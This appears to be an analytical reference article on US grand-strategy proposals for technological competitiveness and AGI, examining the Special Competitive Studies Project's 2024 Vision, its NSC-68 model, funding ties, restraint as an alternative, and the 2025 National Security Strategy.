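# US Grand-Strategy Proposals for Technological Competitiveness and AGI, 2025–2030

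## What a grand strategy for technology is and who proposed one

A grand strategy is a state's plan for using all its means (military, economic, diplomatic, technological) to achieve its main long-term goals. The usual American example is containment, the US policy of checking Soviet expansion during the Cold War. Since 2021, a group of former US officials and technology executives has argued that the United States needs a plan of similar scope for its rivalry with China, one that combines artificial intelligence (AI) with alliances and deterrence. The group is based at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy institute in Arlington, Virginia, that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded and chairs. SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024; "the Vision") presents the argument most fully. SCSP modeled it on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper in which President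 Truman's advisers made the case for containment.

### Grand strategy, technology policy and defense strategy

A technology policy is narrower than a grand strategy because it is a list of measures for one sector. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, put billions of dollars into American chip factories and research. A defense strategy sets out what the armed forces should be able to do, against whom and with what weapons. SCSP has also proposed a defense strategy, Offset-X, which would use dispersed forces, teams of people and machines, and better software to counter China's military advances.

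Neither kind of document explains what a president should do when good measures conflict. Suppose Washington wants to stop China from buying a certain chipmaking machine, and the only manufacturer is in an allied country that would lose the sales. Export-control officials see a benefit, diplomats see a dispute with an ally, and military planners may want both the ban and the use of that ally's ports. A grand strategy is meant to settle beforehand which of these aims comes first.

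*A Competitiveness Agenda*, part of SCSP's first report, argued that the United States had been acting sector by sector, and late. On chips, AI and 5G wireless networks, it said, policymakers had acted boldly but only after a rival had gained ground, a pattern it called "strategic tech whack-a-mole". It proposed a standing process for picking important technologies, with an action plan for each, as part of an agenda that also covered foreign policy, defense and intelligence.

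SCSP's Vision says that the state of the world demands "a grand strategy", but a page later it says that SCSP does not intend the document as an all-encompassing one and prefers "a technology-first vision". A technology-first plan starts from the premise that technology matters more to the outcome than, say, public debt, geography or domestic politics, while a full grand strategy would need to include an argument for that premise.

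### Deterrence, AGI and computing power

Deterrence means preventing an act by making it look futile or too harmful to whoever attempts it. Deterrence by denial leads the attacker to expect failure. For example, a coastal state hides mobile anti-ship missiles along its shore so that an invading navy expects to lose its transports before any troops land. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. A nuclear-armed submarine on patrol cannot stop an attack on its home country, but the attacker knows that the crew could destroy its cities afterward. Punishment therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker believes the threat, since the defender would have to carry it out after the damage was done. In 2022, SCSP's staff raised a concern closer to denial, writing that doubts about the US military's capacity to meet its commitments could tempt rivals to use force.

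Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. Researchers and companies disagree about whom the machine has to match (an average adult, a specialist, or every specialist at once), whether physical work counts, and whether high test scores are enough if the system cannot do a whole job unaided. SCSP's Vision mentions a very high bar, general capability in virtually all tasks with knowledge exceeding that of all humanity, but attributes it to "some" and adds that the exact definition is still evolving. An unsettled definition is awkward for a government that proposes to reach AGI before its rivals, because two advisers looking at the same test results could disagree, one telling the president that the race is over and the other that it has years to run.

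A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running vast numbers of calculations on specialized chips. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to run those calculations. Because only a few countries and companies can afford enough of it, strategists treat chips as a resource to secure for their own country and withhold from a rival.

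### From the Rockefeller project to the commission on AI

SCSP's founders modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller, later governor of New York and vice president, launched in 1956 with Henry Kissinger in charge. Kissinger gathered people from industry, universities and government, and their papers became a book, *Prospect for America*. In a letter that opens SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Kissinger recalled that the project had aimed to explain matters the government may have found hard to tell the public, and to build consensus on what to do about them. He saw the United States again facing both new technology with economic and military effects and a contest for strategic advantage with one great power.

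SCSP mainly borrowed the format, a private project with well-known figures from both parties and a national agenda. Its staff were more careful about borrowing the content, warning that the United States "cannot rerun the Cold War playbook" because the system that had produced Cold War technology no longer existed. In that system, government, industry and universities had worked together, with federal money setting much of the direction. Venture capital had since reduced the government's influence, but it largely avoided expensive research that promised no quick return.

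The more direct predecessor is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked under a mandate from Congress from 2018 to 2021. Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its final report is 756 pages long. Schmidt and Work summarized it in one sentence in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

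"Defend" referred to hostile states, criminals and terrorists who would use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and cheap armed drones. "Compete" referred to China, which the two men described as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to write the strategy. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip manufacturing. They expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

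NSCAI's *The Final Report* combined competition with cooperation. The commission asked the new White House body to look for areas of international cooperation, and it wanted the United States to work with competitors as well as allies to reduce the strategic risks of AI-enabled weapons.

### Who runs SCSP and who pays for it

Schmidt announced the new institute on October 5, 2021, soon after the commission closed. According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), his years on two government advisory bodies had convinced him that the country needed to "think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". The founders also thought the commission's work was unfinished, because it had studied AI and they had come to believe that the same plan should cover biotechnology, energy, computing and manufacturing.

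SCSP's board of advisors is bipartisan. Work joined it, along with Michèle Flournoy, an undersecretary of defense under President Obama; Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration; and Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. According to SCSP's team page, the commission's chief of staff, general counsel, director of operations and head of communications also took senior posts there.

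Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* identified SCSP's funder as the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a family nonprofit. SCSP describes itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of a Schmidt fund. Schmidt thus went from chairing a public commission to financing its successor, which has much of the same staff and message.

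Schmidt also invests in the field he advises on. In 2021 he headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, a start-up reportedly valued at $1 billion that markets AI systems to the Pentagon. EPIC (2021), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sued for the commission's records and learned that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, when such forms usually run to a dozen at most. His website lists Innovation Endeavors, an early-stage venture firm, beside SCSP. Other people around the institute have similar ties. Flournoy and Work were both advising SparkCognition Government Services, an AI contractor, when they joined the board, and SCSP's list of current and former expert advisors includes the venture investors Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman along with scholars and retired officials. EPIC had criticized the commission for the same kind of ties, pointing out that its members included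 executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defense contracts.

Newsio (2022), reposting a CNBC report, quoted Walter Shaub, an ethics expert at the Project on Government Oversight, who held that nobody leading a commission on government AI should make private AI investments at the same time. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that Schmidt had complied fully with the rules, and SCSP's spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawyers would closely monitor any potential conflicts. These positions are compatible, since the rules may permit what Shaub thinks unwise.

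Another holding complicates the picture of Schmidt as someone who profits from alarm about China. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* reported that his foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, while he was leading the commission. According to Quartz, the money went through a feeder fund to Hillhouse Capital, a private equity group with Chinese AI companies in its portfolio.

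SCSP's arguments can be sound regardless of who funds them, and much of its case rests on facts that anyone can check. Its backers' interests matter more when it recommends federal spending in markets where they invest, or when readers have only its judgment to rely on.

### The 2022 report and its picture of defeat

SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* in September 2022, after 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts. SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022) describes it as the staff's synthesis and "not a 'consensus' report". The staff judged that China led in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries. They judged that the United States had modest leads in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space technology and cloud computing. They also gave it a small lead in AI, where they thought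 China was catching up quickly. They acknowledged that other analysts assessed these competitions differently.

The report then describes what losing would look like. It lists the developments separately, but they connect. Chinese companies build the supply chains for the next wave of technologies, collect most of the new wealth, and displace American firms in cloud services, social media and search. Countries that depend on Chinese networks, including some US allies, become unwilling to oppose Beijing in a crisis. The same networks give Beijing data on foreign citizens, influence over what they read, and a way to threaten power grids and ports. Cheap, mass-produced autonomous weapons erode the US military advantage. With a weaker force and hesitant allies, Washington gives up its position on Taiwan, and China annexes the island. Beijing then cuts off supplies of rare earth minerals and the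 most advanced chips, 92 percent of which came from Taiwan, and the United States falls into a depression.

SCSP called a losing scenario plausible but gave no probability for it or for any of its steps, some of which are better supported than others. Dependence on Taiwanese chips was already a fact in 2022. That buyers of Chinese network equipment would align with Beijing is a forecast, and SCSP's staff conceded in the same report that most nations do not want to choose between the two powers. The worst of the damage follows from the loss of Taiwan, which could happen if deterrence failed even while American companies led in every technology on the list, and might not happen if deterrence held while they fell behind. This is a good reason to plan for technology and defense together, as SCSP wants, but a poor reason to think that the technology race decides everything else.

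### The three claims

By 2024 SCSP's case rested on three claims. The broadest is that technology, alliances and deterrence need one strategy because failure in any of them spreads to the others. A skeptic could accept that all three areas matter but doubt that a single plan would serve them better than several good policies run separately.

SCSP also argues that it is no longer enough for Washington to manage crises, and that "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive". Crisis management means containing each confrontation as it arises so that it does not grow into war. Escalation red-teaming means playing the adversary in advance to find how it might escalate in response to one's own action (it is unrelated to testing AI models for misbehavior). SCSP's position was at least a change of emphasis, since two years earlier it had wanted a new relationship with Beijing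 partly "to mitigate the risks of escalation".

SCSP called 2025 to 2030 a critical window in the 2022 report and wrote in the Vision that success in those years is critical. Bajraktari said in *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, a sponsored feature in *Foreign Affairs*, that whoever wins the technology competition will set the global rules and that this decade will lay the foundations for the rest of the century.

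## The case for national mobilization in the 2024 Vision for Competitiveness

The broadest of SCSP's claims, that technology, alliances and deterrence need one strategy, depends on a longer argument about the state of the world and the choices open to Washington. SCSP spreads that argument over most of the Vision's 78 pages, but it comes down to five steps:

1. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea act as a tacit coalition, the "Axis of Disruptors", against the US-led order.
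2. The contest over technology will decide who prevails.
3. The United States can continue on its present course, withdraw from the world, or mobilize the technological, economic and military strength of the free world.
4. Continuing and withdrawing would both fail.
5. Therefore the United States should mobilize.

The case for mobilization holds only if SCSP has considered every option and mobilization would not fail too. SCSP examines the political, economic, military and technological effects of the two options it rejects, and finds dangers in all four areas. It does not examine its own proposal in the same way, and moves directly to what mobilization would involve.

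### What winning would look like

*What Does Winning Look Like?*, the central chapter of SCSP's Vision, describes victory as a worldwide condition. Democracies would be the richest countries and the home of new industries, and their supply chains would have no weak points. Steady innovation would offset rivals' military spending and deter them from open aggression and "greyzone" attacks (hostile acts too small to start a war). The internet would be open and resilient, with disinformation only at its margins.

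SCSP wants the country to recover its confidence, defend an international order of open, democratic states, and build up what Schmidt calls innovation power, the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technology as a source of national strength. *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, SCSP's announcement accompanying the report, puts confidence first.

A president could not easily tell from this whether the United States was winning. No large economy has ever had supply chains without weak points, and SCSP does not say how few would be acceptable. SCSP is also unclear about what should happen to the adversaries. It wants to contain them and discredit their model of government, but it doubts that China's economic and demographic troubles will bring down the Communist Party. It also hopes to test whether the four governments might eventually accept a rules-based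 order. Victory would then mean a long coexistence with governments that behave better, which is a more modest goal than one would expect from a document about an existential contest.

### The present course, withdrawal and mobilization

SCSP dates the current US approach to 2017, when the first Trump administration made competition with China and Russia its main concern. It credits that administration and Biden's with reviving the Quad (a grouping with Australia, India and Japan), forming the AUKUS defense pact with Australia and Britain, bringing Japan and South Korea closer together, and investing in a larger NATO. They also screened Chinese investment and funded new chip factories. Yet Russia invaded Ukraine, Iran became the first state in more than three decades to attack Israel directly, and Iran's allies in Yemen disrupted shipping in the Red Sea.

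SCSP concludes from these events that American deterrence has eroded in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, while the country still funds its forces as if in peacetime. A war in several regions at once could overwhelm them. Washington was also pushing Chinese goods out of American supply chains without opening its market further to allies, which SCSP worries could raise prices and slow growth. Finally, SCSP fears that crises abroad will make Americans want to withdraw, and that withdrawal will bring on more crises.

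SCSP argues against withdrawal, beginning with the danger to US allies. If they lost American support, it expects that Russia would test NATO's eastern and southern flanks and that Japan and South Korea would consider building their own nuclear weapons. It can hardly imagine Taiwan remaining free. The United States also relies on imports, which equaled 14 percent of its GDP in 2022 and are often hard to replace, and American technology companies rely on foreign customers, capital and researchers. SCSP also doubts that withdrawal would last, because it expects rivals to fill the vacuum until the United States had to return, with fewer allies and a harder task.

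SCSP divides mobilization into three pillars. Under "Reimagine the Endless Frontier", a title that recalls Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on science policy, the government would lead national programs in AI and other critical technologies and rebuild its partnership with industry and universities. Under the peace and security pillar, it would use those technologies to strengthen the armed forces, intelligence agencies, diplomacy and alliances. The economic pillar would restore American manufacturing and the trade ties and skilled workforce it needs.

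Most of the mobilization proposed in the 2024 Vision for Competitiveness extends what the two administrations had already begun. It differs from current policy mainly in scale, so its cost is an important part of the argument.

### NSC-68 as a model

SCSP's Vision borrows structure and wording, as well as ambition, from the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). It reuses the section headings "Background of the Present World Crisis" and "Fundamental Purpose of the United States", and it turns a section on the Kremlin's "fundamental design" into an annex on the fundamental designs of Beijing, Moscow, Tehran and Pyongyang. *NSC 68* favored a rapid build-up of the free world's "political, economic, and military strength". SCSP's version replaces "political" with "technological".

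The 1950 paper came after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and the Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China that October. Truman ordered a review of American objectives, and a committee under Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, finished it in April 1950. The committee argued that Soviet leaders meant to subvert or destroy the governments of the non-communist world and were working first toward control of the Eurasian land mass.

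Nitze's committee thought the United States had far more economic potential than the Soviet Union and, for the time being, a marked lead in atomic weapons. But American ready forces were too small to defeat a local attack, so the United States would have to either treat each one as a cause for general war or let it pass with a protest. The National Security Council paper gave 1954 as the year when growing Soviet atomic strength might make this position disastrous, and proposed rearming before then.

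According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the report unnerved Truman and at first seemed likely to be forgotten. Then North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950. Military spending more than tripled within three years, and containment became a worldwide military commitment. Air & Space Forces Magazine holds that the invasion vindicated Nitze. It did confirm that a communist government might use force where American forces were thin, but it could not show that Moscow had a plan for world domination, which was the claim Nitze's critics inside the government disputed.

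George Kennan, who first proposed containment and held Nitze's job before him, thought the Soviet threat was limited and mainly political. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he judged the Soviet Union by its intentions, and his colleagues were unwilling to risk his being wrong. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* adds that he believed Stalin feared overextending Soviet power, and that he expected NSC-68 to make American policy rigid, simplistic and militaristic.

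Charles Bohlen, another of the State Department's Soviet specialists, shared the doubt but drew a different conclusion. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum for a later review of the policy, he called estimates of Soviet intentions "highly speculative". He argued that the case for rearmament did not depend on them, because nobody disputed that the Soviet Union was a heavily armed totalitarian state that kept trying to increase its military strength.

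SCSP pays tribute to Kissinger in the Vision's opening pages. He declassified NSC-68 in the 1970s, but reportedly thought it was "based on a flawed premise". The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, takes the remark from a book by Jerry Sanders.

Bohlen's reasoning would strengthen SCSP's case. China's factories, its claim to Taiwan and its military budget, which by SCSP's count has grown at least 6.6 percent a year for three decades, are documented. They would justify a large American technology effort whether or not Beijing has a plan for world leadership or shares one with Moscow. The parallel with NSC-68 shifts attention from this evidence to the adversaries' intentions, which are much less certain.

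The parallel is also weak economically. SCSP itself notes that China is much more integrated into the world economy than the Soviet Union was in the 1950s. The United States traded little with the Soviet bloc and could cut it off with little economic harm. A similar break with China would hurt American manufacturers and several allies, so the United States would need to reassess the old approach before using it again.

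SCSP quotes Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, who wanted NSC-68 to "bludgeon the mass mind" of senior officials so that the president could decide and have his decision carried out. People who write for that purpose have little reason to dwell on doubts. Yet Nitze's committee was more candid than SCSP in warning that its own program "will be costly; it will be dangerous", and that announcing it could give Moscow a propaganda advantage and alarm some friendly countries until the new forces were ready.

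### A coalition or a marriage of convenience

SCSP's best evidence for the Axis of Disruptors comes from the war in Ukraine, which Russia sustained with material support from China, Iran and North Korea. The four governments also help one another evade sanctions and give each other diplomatic cover in international organizations, and China, Iran and Russia have held joint naval exercises. But SCSP calls the relationship "a marriage of convenience", concedes that the four may not yet coordinate the timing of their actions, and says that distrust keeps them from formal alliances. (On this last point it overlooked the mutual defense treaty that China and North Korea signed in 1961.)

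The Vision's annex portrays China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as less alike than their collective name suggests. China wants to become the leading power in every field. Russia wants the kind of influence it had in Soviet times, and uses its nuclear arsenal to deter China as well as NATO. Iran wants to dominate its own region, and North Korea mainly wants to keep the Kim family in power. All four want a weaker United States, but they would have trouble agreeing on what should come next.

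Soon after the Vision was published, Russia and North Korea began cooperating more closely than SCSP had expected. They signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024, and North Korea then sent thousands of soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. Iran got much less help from its partners. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in Operation Midnight Hammer, Russia and China condemned the attacks but sent no forces. HSToday's *Trump’s 2025 National Security Strategy* lists a weakened Iran among the conditions that Washington hoped to exploit afterward.

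This record looks more like a set of separate bargains than a bloc. Each government helped a partner when it found the burden acceptable and stood aside when it did not. A single global strategy against all four would make sense if they were a bloc, because a defeat for one would weaken the others. But if their bargains are separate, Washington can deal with each government separately and may even gain by offering one of them better terms.

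SCSP's strongest worry does not depend on coordination within the axis. China could attack Taiwan simply because American ships and missiles were committed to the Middle East, so even a planner who thinks the axis is mostly a label has to prepare for two wars at once.

### Whether technology decides the outcome

SCSP calls success in the technology contest the "sine qua non of victory", meaning that nothing else can succeed without it. History supports this view to a degree. The United States offset larger Soviet armies in Europe with its lead in nuclear technology in the 1950s, and with stealth, precision weapons and microprocessors in the 1970s and 1980s. SCSP expects AI, biotechnology, advanced networks, computing, energy and manufacturing to have a similar effect. It also expects the nations that prepare for AGI to gain an advantage.

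But the failures that SCSP cites against the present course are hard to reconcile with this view. American superiority in technology was not enough to deter Russia from invading Ukraine, or even poorer forces from threatening shipping in the Red Sea. Russia was far behind the United States in most of the technologies on SCSP's list when it invaded, and the Vision's annex says it has struggled at the leading edge of science since the Soviet collapse. By SCSP's own account, the weakness that Ukraine exposed was American industry's inability to sustain a long war or supply new weapons such as drones in large numbers.

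SCSP can answer that innovation power includes the ability to adopt and produce a technology, so having too few drones is also a failure of innovation power. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the claim less informative. If innovation power includes factories, stockpiles and procurement, then saying it decides the contest is close to saying that the stronger country wins.

It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a country that falls steadily behind in technology will find it hard to deter anyone, however good its diplomacy. On this view, technology is necessary but not decisive, and SCSP says something similar elsewhere in the Vision: "relying on technology alone will not be enough." AGI could make technology decisive if it gave its first owner a sudden and lasting advantage, and the past would then be a poor guide. SCSP asserts that AGI is important but does not estimate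 how large that advantage would be.

### Restraint as a fourth course

In NSC 68, Nitze's committee considered three courses of action similar in number to SCSP's, plus a preventive war against the Soviet Union. One argument for war, which the committee called powerful, was that free countries might be unable to mobilize except in wartime. The committee rejected preventive war because an atomic attack would probably not force the Kremlin to surrender, Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

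The committee also discussed negotiation at length and decided that talks could not be a strategy on their own, because the Soviet Union would concede nothing important while the balance of power was moving in its favor. But talks could still win public support for rearmament, reduce the risk of war in the meantime, and record Soviet concessions as American strength grew.

SCSP had good reason to leave out preventive war, but less reason to say so little about negotiation. On that subject it offers little more than advice to mix diplomacy with coercion. It also considers no option between worldwide mobilization and what it calls a "full-blown isolationist policy".

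Restraint, a school of strategy that favors fewer military commitments and more trade and diplomacy, belongs in that gap. In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of CSIS adapt restraint to AI.

Lonergan and Jensen argue that geography and nuclear weapons protect the United States so well that it does not need to be the strongest power everywhere, and that most military interventions are unnecessary at best. By the same reasoning, a Chinese lead in AI would, in their view, matter only if it grew large enough to endanger American security. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, and they expect AI to have several centers of power, as nuclear weapons do.

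They also think AI will change economies most of all. Amazon, Google and Meta together invested about $257 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. Lonergan and Jensen cite a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. A government that wants a share of this should focus on data, computing power, cheap energy and supply chains at home, and regulate lightly enough for its companies to grow.

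The United States cannot make everything it needs, however. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have chipmaking skills that would be hard to move, while China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of rare earth minerals. During a trade dispute with Washington, China restricted exports of critical minerals and then relented. CSIS sees this episode as a sign of the danger in an AI strategy that relies on trade restrictions. Since restraint does not require holding China back, the United States can use milder economic measures and keep its access to these materials.

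Europe would take on more of its own defense, which Lonergan and Jensen consider good for the United States. Washington would put more effort into looser partnerships among states, companies and sovereign wealth funds, which would supply chips, minerals and capital. The military could replace some personnel with AI-enabled machines, such as the uncrewed aircraft the Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters, and the defense budget could shrink without a loss of combat power.

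Lonergan and Jensen admit that some of the parts conflict. Many Americans who want fewer foreign commitments also want tariffs, less immigration and limits on sharing data abroad, which would deprive AI companies of markets, talent and training data. The companies want access to the whole world, while the government wants production at home. Light regulation also has critics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears a catastrophic arms race unless developers can keep AI systems aligned with what people want.

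SCSP's case against withdrawal answers some of this. Its economic objections mostly don't apply, because restraint would keep foreign trade, investment and research ties. Its military objections are harder to dismiss. Lonergan and Jensen want dependable access to Taiwanese chips, but they would judge a threat by its effect on the American homeland. China could cut off the chips by seizing Taiwan without attacking the homeland. SCSP would add that a smaller American presence in Asia makes such a seizure more likely. Lonergan and Jensen do not say whether the United States should fight for the island. An advocate of restraint might reply that a war over Taiwan could destroy the chip factories anyway. That is a reason to have other suppliers, which Lonergan and Jensen concede would take a long time to build up.

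The two sides also disagree about how large an advantage AI can give. A policy of restraint permits a stronger response if a rival's lead becomes large enough to endanger American security. By Lonergan and Jensen's standard, the United States would need something like SCSP's program if AGI enabled China to find and disable American nuclear submarines. The case for mobilization would be much weaker if AGI mainly brought faster growth and better software.

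### Cost and priorities

SCSP describes its plan as "technology-first" and not a complete grand strategy. This lowers the standard that the plan has to meet, but the plan still needs to discuss cost. SCSP asks readers to choose among three courses for the whole country, and they cannot do that without some idea of what each course would require and what it would delay.

Nitze's committee did not give a total cost for its program either, but it openly acknowledged the burden. It calculated that the Soviet Union was devoting about 40 percent of its resources to the military and investment, while the United States spent about 22 percent of its output on the military, foreign assistance and investment. The committee argued that the country could afford far more because consumption had risen by about a fifth during the Second World War, even as the government took an enormous share of output.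 To pay for the program, the National Security Council paper lists higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending among its measures.

SCSP sets a target for federal research spending but gives no total for the military, industrial and diplomatic parts of its plan. It proposes no tax increase or offsetting cut, although it acknowledges that Washington faces fiscal and political limits. It proposes about a dozen new public bodies, including a Joint Futures Command for the military, an agency for open-source intelligence and a commission on the future of work. It calls for 500 advanced factories in one chapter and 1,000 in another, which suggests that no one had yet estimated their cost.

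Its regional priorities are not much clearer. SCSP expects the Indo-Pacific to be the center of geopolitical competition for the rest of the century, but it also wants to win in Ukraine and prevent escalation in the Middle East and Northeast Asia. If Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan all asked for the same air-defense missiles in a year when American factories could supply only one of them, Taiwan would seem to come first. But SCSP also treats lost deterrence in any region as a danger to the others, so a president would still have to make a choice that a grand strategy is supposed to settle in advance.

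### The 2025 National Security Strategy

The second Trump administration set out its own strategy in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which it released on December 4, according to Lawfare. The document describes strategy as a plan that connects ends with means and sets priorities. It dismisses earlier American strategies as "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states", a criticism to which SCSP's picture of victory is also open.

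The White House's position on technology and industry is close to SCSP's. One of its five core foreign policy interests is that American technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It calls for a "national mobilization" to design cheap defenses, produce modern weapons in quantity and bring military supply chains home. It also wants to deter war in the Indo-Pacific, and argues that deterrence and economic growth will reinforce each other as the American economy expands from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s.

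The two disagree about the international order. The White House rejects global domination as a goal and says the United States will no longer prop up the world order "like Atlas." It wants allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions and NATO members to meet their pledge to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense. It ranks the Western Hemisphere first among the regions. The Monroe Doctrine warned European powers in the nineteenth century to stay out of the Americas, and under a new "Trump Corollary" to it, the United States would deny competitors from outside the hemisphere military positions and strategically vital assets there.

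Several of SCSP's other recommendations also conflict with the White House's positions. SCSP wants to promote democratic values, even directly to the people of rival states, while the White House seeks good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. SCSP wants many more visas for skilled immigrants in critical technologies, but the White House warns against using merit as a reason to open the labor market to "global talent" that undercuts American workers. The administration also had different plans for members of the supposed axis. According to HSToday's summary, the administration hoped to end the war in Ukraine and restore strategic stability with Russia.

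None of SCSP's three courses describes this combination, and outside analysts have not settled on a name for it. Castleberry Hernandez (2026), in *Rethinking the 2025 White House National Security Strategy*, reports that some experts see a turn toward a regional and more isolationist posture. Vanda Felbab-Brown, writing for the Brookings Institution, sees an assertion of the kind of neo-imperialist presence in Latin America that has long caused resentment there. Talmadge (2025), in *Breaking down Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy*, argues that the document is not a coherent strategy. Lonergan and Jensen approve of the administration's deregulation of AI and energy but object to its growing number of military operations and its restrictions on trade and immigration.

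SCSP warned in 2024 that Americans might tire of the present course and retreat if it kept falling short. The White House's complaint about "forever global burdens" is close to the reaction SCSP feared, but the administration kept AI leadership and industrial mobilization among its main aims. The technology program can therefore appeal to people who reject the worldwide commitments SCSP attached to it, and it has to be justified separately from those commitments.

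## Innovation power and national technology programs

SCSP bases its technology program on innovation power, which it regards as a new form of national strength alongside military, diplomatic, economic and soft power. The term covers adopting technologies as well as inventing them, so a country that invents something but leaves others to produce it has only part of the power it could have had.

### From invention to influence

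SCSP argues that inventions lead to world influence in several steps. A laboratory or company invents something, manufacturers learn to make it cheaply, and businesses and armed forces put it to use. The country that supplies it can then earn most of the profits, set the technical standards and put pressure on customers who depend on it. In the Vision, SCSP accepts that a technology strategy has little geopolitical effect until it produces capabilities that are in use.

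SCSP's *Winning the Race for the Technology Stack of the Future*, a January 2025 memo written for the incoming Trump administration, describes a pattern in which the United States pioneers a technology while China adopts it, refines it and produces it at scale. SCSP's examples include 5G and electric vehicle batteries. It blames most of these losses on a lack of resources, organization and policy rather than a lack of inventions.

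Batteries fit this pattern, but more public money might not have changed the result. Researchers at the University of Texas identified lithium iron phosphate as a battery material in the 1990s, and Chinese companies later used it to make cheap batteries for electric cars. A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company that also made such batteries, won a large federal grant in 2009 to build factories. It went bankrupt in 2012, partly because few Americans were yet buying electric cars, and a Chinese company bought most of its business.

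With 5G, the difficulty came after deployment. China won the race to deploy commercial networks around the world, but SCSP still describes self-driving vehicles and software-run factories as "long-anticipated applications" that newer network standards should make possible. A country can therefore build the equipment first and wait years for much of the economic benefit, and it is even less certain to gain political influence over the buyers.

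### Why SCSP wants more than AI

SCSP calls leadership in AI "necessary but insufficient" because AI depends on other technologies, both to run and to have an effect in the physical world. If an AI model designed a better battery, a country without battery factories would have to let someone else make it. The model itself needs chips and electricity, and SCSP warns that demand for both is growing much faster than chips are improving. It therefore proposes a national "moonshot" in each of five other fields, meaning a government-led effort toward one ambitious technical goal, with its own budget and an accountable leader.

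| Technology | Its connection with AI | National program SCSP proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | AI can speed up the design of drugs and materials if it has good biological data | "Medshield", a standing system to detect and counter dangerous pathogens |
| Advanced networks | Machines need fast, reliable links to exchange data | Communication by laser through air, space and water |
| Computing and microelectronics | Chips train and run AI models | Computers that combine several kinds of hardware |
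| Next-generation energy | Data centers need power, and AI can help researchers design new energy systems | Several fusion pilot plants supplying the grid within a decade |
| Advanced manufacturing | AI and robots can make factories faster and more flexible | 500 advanced factories |

Success is easier to judge for some of these programs than for others. It would be clear whether a fusion plant was delivering power to the grid. The factory goal, which the Vision elsewhere sets at 1,000, is much less precise. SCSP wants "software-defined, intelligent factories", but that phrase describes a degree of automation, so officials could count or exclude a new plant depending on how much automation they required.

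### Research money

SCSP's broadest spending target is to raise federal research and development from 0.73 percent of GDP in 2022 to 1 percent by 2030. SCSP compares this to the Apollo years, although federal research spending peaked at nearly 1.9 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s. In a $30 trillion economy, the target amounts to $300 billion a year. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026) reports that the government directed $200 billion to research in the physical and life sciences. The two figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest that spending is still well below the target.

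The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would not bring it much closer. The Department of Energy, one of the main federal funders of science, asked for $53.9 billion, about 10 percent more than Congress had approved for 2026. The increase would go to the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows the rest of the department's budget falling by 11 percent, to $21.1 billion. FedScoop reports that the department's Office of Science would receive $7.1 billion, a 13 percent cut, and would have to support the administration's new AI program for science from that sum. Congress makes the final decision. Scientific American reports that Democrats at a House hearing pressed Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about cuts to science agencies.

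SCSP wanted $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026. Actual spending has stayed near $3.3 billion a year for the past four years, about a tenth of that target, according to *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). The commission behind this final report, convened in October 2025 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, still calls the $32 billion "a worthy goal".

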